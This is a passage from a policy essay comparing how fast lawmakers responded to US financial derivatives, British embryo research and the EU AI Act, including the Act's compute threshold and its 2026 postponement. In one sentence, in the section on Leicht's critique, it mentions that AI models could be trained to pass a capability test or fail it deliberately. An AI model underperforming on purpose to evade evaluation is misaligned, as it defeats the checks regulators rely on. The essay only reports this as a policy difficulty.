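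Officials fail to foresee a harm when they receive no usable warning or do not understand the one they receive. More foresight can help in these cases, but it does little when officials understand both the warning and the proposed response and decide not to act.

The events of 1998 look like a deliberate decision, since three of the most powerful financial officials in the country answered Born's proposal directly and within a day. They underestimated the danger. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority blamed a widespread faith that markets correct themselves and heavy industry lobbying, and called the 2000 Act "a key turning point". It also rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked authority, since "they had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Its examples include the Fed, which could have set standards for mortgage lending, and the SEC, which could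 have required more capital at the big investment banks.

Yet the same majority also found that officials in 2007 and 2008 did not clearly understand the system they oversaw. The two findings are compatible because much of that ignorance came from the earlier decisions. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what risks Lehman faced from its derivatives contracts. Born had asked in 1998 whether dealers should report their trades, but after 2000 the CFTC could not require them to. Collingridge assumed that knowledge of a technology's effects arrives with time, but in this case the government gave up a good way of getting it.

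Less than six months after the CFTC issued its concept release, Congress barred the agency from acting. That is fast for any legislature, so slowness explains little of what happened.

Short electoral horizons do not explain much either. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt were appointees, and Congress gives Fed governors terms of up to 14 years so that they can ignore elections. If fear of voters had been the obstacle, the Fed should have been especially likely to support Born. Clinton could not run again. Congress passed the 2000 Act five weeks after an election, when House members had almost two years before the next one, and few voters had an opinion on swaps. Campaign money is the most likely way that elections mattered, but the financial industry could offer that to politicians with terms of any length.

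### The case for the 2000 Act

The Act's supporters had defensible reasons at the time. The legal uncertainty was real. The parties to these contracts were mostly large institutions that seemed able to look after themselves, and the biggest dealers were banks, which already had supervisors. Even GAO had dropped its recommendation, and the one serious failure, Long-Term Capital Management, had been resolved without public money.

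Much of this argument is against banning or voiding swaps, which nobody had proposed. Congress could have declared existing contracts valid and still required dealers to report trades and hold capital. It did roughly that in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulated dealers and protected swaps from being voided on these grounds. Michael Greenberger, who ran the CFTC division responsible for the concept release, attributes the deregulation to the 1999 working group report and the 2000 Act (Greenberger 2010).

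The other defence is that derivatives did not cause the crisis, so regulating them would not have prevented it. The inquiry split along party lines on this. As KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011) reported, six Democrats signed the conclusions and four Republicans dissented. (One of the six was Born, whose own account (2013) endorses the findings, so the majority was not a neutral judge of her warning.)

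The majority argued that credit default swaps did damage in three ways. They reassured investors, who then bought more mortgage securities. They made "synthetic" securities possible, which were bets on mortgages that other people owned, so one bad mortgage could produce several losses. And AIG's inability to pay on its swaps threatened firms throughout the system.

In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) blamed the financial crisis on government housing policy, which he held responsible for 27 million risky mortgages, half of all mortgages in the country. He called AIG "an outlier", the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps, and noted that Lehman's default on its own swaps had caused no significant losses at other firms. He added that blaming people for lacking foresight was pointless because policymakers "cannot legislate prescience".

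The other three dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, took a middle position in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They listed a worldwide credit bubble first among the causes and pointed out that banks also failed in several European countries with stricter rules than America's. They found that derivatives unconnected with credit played no meaningful part in the crisis. But they accepted that synthetic securities had magnified the bets on housing, that ineffective regulation was partly to blame for AIG's failure, and that the government rescued AIG because it had sold so many credit default swaps to other large firms.

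The dissenters have the stronger argument about the origin of the crisis. House prices would have fallen whatever Congress had done about swaps, and most of the swaps market in 2010 had nothing to do with mortgages. Wallison's claim about AIG is weaker, since the rescue paid the firms to which AIG owed money, and nobody can know how many would have failed without it. The case for acting on Bowsher's warning does not depend on what caused the crisis. He had warned that taxpayers might have to bail out a derivatives dealer and that insurers' affiliates were a gap in regulation, and AIG fitted both parts of the warning. Acting on it in 1994 would not have required foreseeing the crisis.

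### Dodd-Frank and its deadlines

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after the AIG rescue. Wallison complained that Congress had not waited for its own inquiry, which reported six months later. The Act required dealers to register, hold capital and report trades. It also moved standard swaps into clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller, guarantee payment and collect deposits from both. CFTC chairman Gary Gensler, who had supported the 2000 Act as a Treasury official, said that derivatives had "played a central role" in the crisis (Gensler 2010, *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*).

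Congress left the details to the agencies, mainly the CFTC and, for swaps on a single company or security, the SEC. It gave them 360 days, until July 2011, to write most of the rules, and they missed that deadline by a wide margin.

| Duty | Deadline for the rule | Duty began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large swap dealers register with the CFTC | July 2011 | December 2012 | 17 months |
| Clearing of the most standard swaps | July 2011 | March 2013 | 20 months |
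| Deposits on swaps outside clearing houses | July 2011 | September 2016 | 5 years |
| New limits on speculators' holdings of commodities | January to April 2011 | January 2022 | About 11 years |
| Dealers in single-company credit default swaps register with the SEC | July 2011 | November 2021 | 10 years |

Some of each gap is normal, because the deadline applied to writing the rule and companies then needed time to comply. The last row is still remarkable because of its connection to AIG. The swaps that brought AIG down, a minority of those it had sold, covered individual mortgage-linked securities. Congress gave the SEC authority over that type of swap, so dealers in the closest product registered 13 years after the rescue. By then, most of the large dealers had long been registered with the CFTC for their other swaps.

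The delays went beyond derivatives. Agencies across the government had to write nearly 400 rules under the Act. By July 2013 the deadlines for about 280 of them had passed, and agencies had finished fewer than 40% of those.

The CFTC had a small staff and about 60 rules to write in a year, so the deadline was probably never realistic. Lawsuits added to the delay. A federal judge threw out the limits on speculators in 2012, and the agency took eight more years to adopt replacements. Elections mattered more here than they had in 1998 or 2000. Republicans won the House in November 2010, four months after the Act became law, and in June 2011 the House voted to cut the CFTC's budget from about $202 million to $172 million. The final budget did not include the cut, but it was far below the $308 million the president had requested.

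### The five dates

| Date | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | May 1994 | GAO asked Congress to regulate all major dealers |
| First formal proposal | July 1994 | Markey's bill, which died; the bill that became Dodd-Frank followed in December 2009 |
| Adoption | July 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act |
| First binding duty | December 2012 | Large swap dealers had to register with the CFTC |
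| First major revision | December 2014 | Congress weakened a rule that made banks move some swaps into separate companies |

A few narrower duties, such as keeping records of existing swaps, began before December 2012, but they covered too little to mark the end of the response time. The first bill came only two months after the warning, and the rules took about two and a half years after the law was adopted. The other 16 years passed between the first bill and the law, and midway through that period Congress legislated in the opposite direction. The response time was about 18 and a half years, or 14 and a half if counted from Born.

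## Embryo research law in Britain since 1978

British embryo law is probably the best evidence that a legislature can keep up with a technology. In 1990 Parliament set a limit on research that no scientist could reach until about 25 years later, and it has since adapted the law several times without replacing it. But Parliament took a long time to pass the law, and parts of it are now out of date.

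In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg in a laboratory and placing the embryo in a woman's womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in July 1978. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. Britain had no law permitting or banning this research.

### The Warnock committee

In July 1982 the government asked a 16-person committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. As *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts, the committee declined to say when a human life begins, because it thought the answer mixed facts with moral judgements. Instead, it asked how far an embryo could develop before research on it became unacceptable.

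Its report, published in July 1984, proposed a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells from which the body's layout develops. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. A US government advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979, when scientists struggled to keep embryos alive at all and two weeks seemed more than enough, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*

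Warnock accepted that the choice of 14 days was partly a matter of convenience. An inspector had to be able to check the limit, and "everyone can count up to 14", she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). The committee also wanted a statutory body to license all the work. Three members opposed any research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specifically for research.

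### The attempted ban

Many MPs agreed with the dissenters. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced a bill to forbid creating or keeping an embryo except to help a particular woman have a child. On 15 February 1985 the Commons backed it in principle by 238 votes to 66.

The Commons gives little time to bills that do not come from the government, and Powell's opponents used it up. On one of the last available days, the Labour MP Dennis Skinner helped fill the time by moving the formal motion for a by-election in Wales, and the bill failed.

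Parliament acted quickly on surrogacy. The birth of Britain's first commercial surrogate baby caused an outcry in January 1985, and by July Parliament had banned commercial surrogacy agencies. If it had dealt with embryo research at that speed, it would probably have banned that too. Whether the delay was a success therefore depends on one's view of embryo research. Ogburn's critics found the same problem in his idea of a lag.

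The Medical Research Council, which distributes public research money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. Its scientists and lay members visited clinics and laboratories, approved projects and applied the 14-day limit. It had no legal powers, so clinics could have ignored it and carried on. But it gave ministers a working model to copy and scientists time to make their case.

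The government consulted the public in 1986, published its plans in 1987 and introduced a bill in November 1989. The bill offered two alternative clauses on embryo research, one allowing it under licence and the other banning it, and the parties let their members vote as they wished. The House of Lords chose licensing by 234 votes to 80 in February 1990, and the Commons did the same by 364 to 193 on 23 April. Four days before the Commons vote, Alan Handyside, Robert Winston and colleagues had reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid an inherited disease, so MPs had a concrete example of the research's benefits.

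It is tempting to say that five years of debate had changed Parliament's mind, but the figures suggest something less dramatic. The votes against research fell only from 238 to 193, while the votes in favour rose from 66 to 364. The 1985 vote took place on a Friday, when many MPs are in their constituencies, and most supporters of research had simply not turned up. (The 1987 election had also replaced some of the members.)

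### How the 1990 Act works

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990. It created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the first regulator of its kind in the world, which took up its powers in August 1991.

Parliament made some of the rules much harder to change than others. The 14-day limit is in the Act itself, so only another Act can move it. Under the wording reprinted in HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2025), no licence can authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The law treats the streak as having appeared by day 14 at the latest, not counting time in storage. Anyone who breaks this rule can go to prison for up to ten years.

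Within the limit, a scientist who wants to create, keep or use a human embryo in the laboratory needs a licence from the HFEA for each project. The applicant must show that the work needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the Act. The original list covered infertility, miscarriage, contraception, congenital disease and the detection of genetic faults. A research licence lasts at most three years, and the HFEA inspects the premises.

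Licensing allows the HFEA to deal with many new techniques without new law. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist in London, applied to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR, a method that had barely existed three years earlier. The HFEA treated this as another research application and approved it in February 2016.

Some matters fall between the two, and for these the Act gives ministers delegated powers. They can add a research purpose, for example, by making regulations, but both Houses must first vote in favour. Members can accept or reject the regulations but not amend them, so a debate can take hours where a bill takes months. (The EU's AI Act also relies on delegated powers.)

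### Stem cells, hybrids and mitochondria

In November 1998 American scientists reported that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into almost any tissue. The Act's list of permitted purposes did not cover research on treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's. After a review by the chief medical officer, ministers proposed regulations adding three purposes: studying how embryos develop, studying serious disease, and using that knowledge to develop treatments. The Commons approved them by 366 votes to 174 in December 2000. The Lords voted 212 to 92 against an attempt to delay them and approved them in January 2001, a little over two years after the stem cell report.

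That same year, a gap appeared in the drafting of the 1990 Act, which defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation. Cloning involves no fertilisation, because scientists put the nucleus of an adult cell into an emptied egg. On 15 November 2001 the High Court accepted an anti-abortion group's argument that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Nineteen days later, a new Act made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. Higher courts then reversed the ruling and held that the 1990 Act had always covered cloned embryos. Bennett Moses described this kind of uncertainty, and both Parliament and the courts dealt with it fairly well.

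Parliament overhauled the Act in 2008. The fiercest argument was about hybrid embryos, which scientists wanted to make by putting human DNA into animal eggs because women's eggs were scarce. In May the Commons rejected a ban by 336 votes to 176, and in October it passed the whole bill by 355 to 129. Very little came of the hybrids, which is a risk of legislating early. In *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson said that the science had not justified the parliamentary time spent on it.

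The 2008 Act also gave ministers a power that proved much more useful. They could permit, by regulation, a treatment to prevent children from inheriting mitochondrial disease once they thought it was ready. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors in Newcastle were developing a technique to avoid this. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. The child gets almost all its DNA from its parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor. The 1990 Act would not have allowed this in treatment.

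From 2011 the HFEA organised scientific reviews and a public consultation on mitochondrial donation. In February 2015 the Commons approved regulations allowing it by 382 votes to 128 after a 90-minute debate, and the Lords approved them by 280 to 48. The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017 and decides each patient's case separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight healthy babies, whose faulty mitochondrial DNA was either undetectable or at levels not expected to cause disease. The children are still too young for anyone to know the long-term effects.

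In 2008 Parliament created a power to allow mitochondrial donation through regulations. It approved those regulations in 2015, and researchers in Newcastle reported the resulting births in 2025. Parliament could plan this far ahead because scientists had already described what they hoped to do.

### The 14-day limit becomes a constraint

In 2016 two teams, one American and one British, grew human embryos for close to two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that both stopped within the 14-day limit, the British team because the law required it and the American team out of respect for an international norm. The British rule had spread widely by then, and *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* finds a version of it in almost every country whose rules specifically allow embryo research.

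The HFEA has a scientific committee to warn it of developments like this. Experts present new topics at the committee's annual horizon scanning meeting, now usually held alongside a large European fertility conference, and the HFEA's board receives a report. Unlike many of the British government's scans, the HFEA's go to the people who license the work, so they have a better chance of affecting a decision.

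A committee of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) discussed the scientific case for extending the 14-day limit on embryo research in October 2024, and in November the HFEA's board voted by a clear majority to recommend a new maximum of 28 days. Many miscarriages happen and some congenital conditions begin in the third and fourth weeks of development, which scientists can hardly study at present. After 28 days they can use tissue from miscarriages and abortions. Under the proposal, a scientist who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify the extra time, and the HFEA would allow only as much as the project needed.

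On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on medical ethics, went slightly further and recommended a 30-day limit. This would let scientists study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The HFEA would write a separate time limit into each project's licence.

Some ethicists are unconvinced. Anna Smajdor, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, says that the original limit hardly restricted anyone, and that scientists began asking for more time as soon as it looked likely to. She adds that the same scientists are the ones promising benefits, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. She is right about the history, which weakens the case for treating the 1990 Act as proof that Parliament can restrain a technology. But the promised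 benefit is more specific this time, because nobody can observe the third week of development without growing embryos past the current limit.

Embryo models are a harder problem for the Act. Scientists make them from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to imitate all or part of an embryo. Thompson said the Act does not explicitly cover them, and called its definition of an embryo vague and arguably inadequate. Ministers can change the definition by regulation, but then the models would fall under the same rules as real embryos. The HFEA's scientific committee advised against that because most models imitate only one tissue or stage. It recommended a separate definition, which would probably need a new Act.

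For now scientists follow a voluntary code, published in July 2024, which provides for an oversight committee to review projects. This is much the same arrangement as in 1985, and critics worry about scientists approving each other's work. The government seemed in no hurry to replace the code. In July 2025 a health minister, Baroness Merron, said the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate embryo models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

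The HFEA asked for a broader reform in *Modernising fertility law* (2023). The King's Speech of May 2026 left it out, which the HFEA's chair called disappointing, according to the minutes in HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026). In a Lords debate that June, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), the government agreed the Act needed updating but said it had no time to do this in the current session. Ten years after scientists reached the limit, Parliament has not voted on it.

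The government attributes the delay to a crowded legislative programme, not an approaching election. If ministers had the power to extend the limit, subject to a vote in both Houses, the change would not have to wait for a place in that programme. But Parliament had a good reason not to create such a power in 1990, because people who disliked the research accepted it partly on the understanding that the limit would be hard to change.

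Winston, by then a Labour peer, argued in the same Lords debate that the HFEA is no longer fit for purpose. He said its inspections were inconsistent, and that a hostile one had driven his closest colleague out of embryo research. He proposed regulating IVF like any other treatment. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, replied that other countries had admired and copied the model. Both have a personal stake, and neither offered much evidence beyond their own experience. Speakers on several sides agreed that the HFEA needs the power to fine clinics, because its main sanctions at present are restricting, suspending or removing a licence, which can hurt patients.

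### Why the design may not transfer

The HFEA regulates a small and visible group. Embryo research needs trained embryologists, a laboratory and embryos that patients have agreed to donate, so very few people could do it in secret. Research applications are so rare that in May 2026 the chair of the licence committee remarked on a meeting that dealt only with them. AI developers also need scarce equipment to train the largest models, but once they publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and adapt it.

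Biology is also why the 14-day limit set in 1990 could still make sense decades later. More money can't make an embryo develop faster, and scientists needed 38 years after Louise Brown's birth to keep one alive in the laboratory for 14 days. AI has no equivalent of the primitive streak, since training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

There was also little commercial competition. Public bodies and charities paid for much of the research, and no company stood to lose a market because it could not keep embryos for a fifteenth day. Adopting the limit therefore required little sacrifice. The Act has worked less well where commercial interests are involved. More than 70% of British fertility patients now pay for their own treatment, and private equity firms back many of the larger clinics. When the online IVF company Apricity closed and left patients stranded, the HFEA had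 no authority over it because it did not run a licensed clinic.

Britain also led the world in IVF in 1990, so it was regulating work done in its own laboratories, which is not true of frontier AI.

### The five dates

| Date | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | May 1979 | A US advisory board proposed a 14-day limit; the Warnock report followed in July 1984 |
| First formal proposal | February 1985 | The Commons debated Powell's ban, which died; the government's bill followed in November 1989 |
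| Adoption | November 1990 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act |
| First binding duty | August 1991 | Researchers and clinics needed a licence from the HFEA |
| First major revision | January 2001 | Regulations added three research purposes |

The surrogacy ban of 1985 does not count as the response because it did not cover research. The response time was therefore about 12 years, or seven if counted from the Warnock report, the first official British document to propose the rules. Scientists and lawyers had been discussing the ethics of this research since the early 1970s, so a stricter count could add several more years.

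Both figures are shorter than the 18 and a half years for American derivatives, but they are still long. Britain had that much time because the technology developed even more slowly. The 14-day limit was in force for about 25 years before it restricted anyone's research.

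## The European Union's AI Act, 2018 to 2028

The Warnock committee proposed a limit that still made sense when Parliament adopted it six years later. European Union legislators, by contrast, had to add a chapter to the AI Act to cover the technology behind ChatGPT, which made large language models famous while they were negotiating the Act.

The Act mostly sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. The added chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products.

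### From guidelines to a proposal

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to advise it on AI. Their voluntary ethics guidelines of April 2019 listed several concerns that the Act later dealt with, including the use of AI to track people, AI systems that pose as humans, and the scoring of citizens. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complained that industry members had objected to calling any of these "red lines".

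The move to binding law began in July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, who needed the Parliament's votes to become Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation in her first 100 days. On day 81 she published a white paper for consultation, which drew replies from more than 1,200 people and organisations. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, nearly 17 months after she took office. The promise was too ambitious, but without it the Commission would probably have started later.

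### The 2024 election as a deadline

A dispute over which committees should lead delayed the Parliament for most of 2021. EU governments settled their position in December 2022 and the Parliament settled its own in June 2023, which left the two sides about six months to agree.

Negotiators had only six months to reach a deal because Europeans would vote on 6 to 9 June 2024 and the Parliament would hold its last full session in late April. Before that session, lawyers had to turn any deal into a clean text and translators had to put it into 24 languages, so negotiators needed a deal around the end of 2023.

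If the Act had missed the date, the next Parliament could still have taken it up. But forming new committees would have taken months, and polls suggested the chamber would be more right-wing. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, was not standing for re-election.

The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023 and ended in a deal late on 8 December. Governments that had resisted binding rules on general-purpose models accepted them, and the Parliament gave up its demand for a complete ban on live facial recognition by the police. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, the Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

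So in this case an election made legislators act faster. Contrary to the simple version of the short-termism argument, most members also voted for duties that would start only after the election, though they could still claim credit for the world's first comprehensive AI law. But in their rush, negotiators left much of the detail to standards, guidelines and a code of practice that nobody had written yet.

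### How general-purpose models got into the Act

Under the 2021 proposal, a system's risk category depended on the purpose its maker intended. The high-risk category included programs for screening job applicants but not those for sorting holiday photographs. A large language model can help with either task, and its developer need not intend any particular use. The model therefore fell outside the main duties until another company turned it into, say, a recruitment tool. That company would have struggled to comply, since it would not know how the developer had trained or tested the model.

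Such models already existed. Eleven months before the proposal, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and write passable prose. In Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg blames the omission for much of the trouble in the final negotiations.

EU governments had noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT, but their answers were cautious:

- In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, proposed a clause saying that general-purpose systems did not fall under the Act merely because they were general-purpose.
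- In May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed the reverse, applying some of the high-risk duties to them.
- On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted a version of the French idea but left the Commission to work out the details later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to affect the text.
- In June 2023 the Parliament voted for direct duties on the developers of "foundation models", including testing for risks, reducing them and documenting training data.
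- In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with the American developers.

The December compromise has two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

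The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The code of practice that explains how to comply was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40% of their top speed would take around a month to do that many. When negotiators settled on the threshold, outside estimates put only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models above it.

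Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a passage in the Act's preamble that says training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Developers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will. The industry's long planning horizon helps the regulator here, because a company that has reserved the chips for a training run should know how large the run will be.

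Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption that a model is dangerous, which the developer can contest, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users or the model's access to tools (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

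The threshold's main weakness appeared six weeks after the Act entered into force, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning" model. Such models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Both methods improve answers by using more computation when someone uses the model, and this computation does not count towards the threshold.

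Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and it answers immediately. Another trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the Act's threshold, but the model uses a hundred times as much computation on each question. The second model may well do better on hard mathematics or programming, yet the Act presumes systemic risk only in the first.

The effect can be large even within one model. In December 2024 the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning test reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation per task. A user with a bigger budget gets a more capable system, so a single number fixed during training can't measure what the model can do.

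This matters less for the leading companies, whose newest models almost certainly exceed 10^25 operations anyway. The Act also counts all the computation used in training, including the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason. The gap mostly affects smaller models that match the previous year's best ones.

### The Commission's power to change it

The negotiators expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a new law. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

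The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. The deadline for objecting falls around the start of May 2029, a few weeks before the next European election is due. The power would not lapse just because Parliament was too busy campaigning to act.

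The Commission did not change the training-compute threshold in the first two years it had the power to do so. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 floating-point operations.

In July 2025, the Commission was preparing to brief governments on plans to update the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported a revision. Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although dozens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

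Raising the threshold would cut the paperwork for models that are no longer remarkable, but it would also make it easier for capable models that rely on computation at the time of use to stay below it. Lowering it would catch more of those models, along with many harmless ones. Neither change solves the problem by itself, which may be part of why the Commission hesitated. Companies also want rules they can plan around, which would be harder if the threshold moved every year.

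### Leicht's criticism and the case for updating

In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the Act's drafters kept writing rules for the technology of the day. They began with rules for finished systems, but the industry moved to general-purpose models. They added a compute threshold and duties before release, but developers moved to computation at the time of use and to releasing models in small, frequent steps. The code of practice then had to adjust the rules again.

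Leicht does not oppose all regulation, and he was glad that an attempt to stop American states from passing AI laws failed. But he doubts that anyone yet knows enough to write a comprehensive law, and he sees problems with both obvious alternatives. Rules that suit any kind of AI, such as whistleblower protection, are useful but too modest for the risks. Conditional rules, which apply only once models reach a certain ability, need better tests than now exist, because developers could train a model to pass a test or to fail it deliberately. Legislators would also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first.

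Emborg's article was published 18 months before Leicht's but contains the best reply to it. She accepts that legislators will misjudge the technology and wants them to make their mistakes easy to correct, through broad delegated powers and a strong AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. She thinks democratic control would survive because the Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act or revoke the delegated power. She answers the objection that changeable rules would deter investors by pointing out that Europe is investing heavily in AI, but this answer is weak because much of the money she cites is public.

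Leicht describes the drafting accurately, although governments had been arguing about general-purpose models for two years before the supposedly last-minute provision. His conclusion is less convincing. Without the flawed threshold in 2023, frontier developers would probably have had no duties in 2025, and most of those duties, such as testing models and reporting incidents, do not depend on how a developer makes its model capable. The threshold determines which models the stricter duties cover, and the Commission can fix the threshold without reopening the law.

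However, Emborg's remedy works only if someone uses it. British ministers used their power over mitochondrial donation seven years after Parliament created it, once the science was ready. The Commission has needed to use its power almost from the beginning, but has so far delayed out of reluctance.

### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, and a year later for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in these duties and in those for general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause within days, then proposed delaying the high-risk duties that November.

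The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the official reasons in its preamble. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies.

The missing standards were a practical problem. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and standards give engineers procedures for meeting such requirements. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, says that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality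 management, in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request.

Some of the relief governments sought was for their own missed deadlines. In comments to the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland backed further discussion of a German suggestion to give countries more time to settle their supervisory structures, or to hold off legal action against those that were late.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties once standards and other guidance were available, with final dates in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council rejected this conditional rule, which was roughly the kind Leicht discusses, in favour of fixed dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

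AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that talks between the institutions collapsed in late April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May. It also says that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied successfully for a separate regime for machinery. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have started. As in 2023, a fixed date seems to have forced a deal. The whole process took just over eight months, less than a quarter of the time the Act had taken.

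Banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Critics objected for opposite reasons. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone those demands without fixing them. Digital rights groups had attacked the wider package of amendments as a retreat from promised protections.

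A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Other recruitment and credit-scoring tools that companies launch during the 16-month delay can therefore stay outside the rules for as long as their design stays much the same. Legislators could have kept the original cutoff date for this exemption, but they postponed it along with the duties.

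The amendment also tightened the law in one place, by banning AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Parliament and the Council added this ban to the Commission's proposal after a public outcry, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the proposal. Legislators needed only months to make the rule once they wanted one, but the response was slower under the five-date test, because an app that "undressed" photographs of women had caused a scandal in 2019.

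Legislators postponed a date that they had set without making sure the standards bodies and national governments could meet it, much as Congress did with the derivatives rules in the Dodd-Frank Act. Electoral pressure is a poor explanation for the postponement, since the next European election was nearly three years away when the amendment passed. Legislators also knew about the risks.

### What 29 experts expected

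A policy Delphi is a survey in which experts answer several rounds of questions, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. It aims to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a policy Delphi about European AI governance, held in mid-2024 as the EU was completing the Act. The researchers invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all.

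In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps. The rest were neutral.

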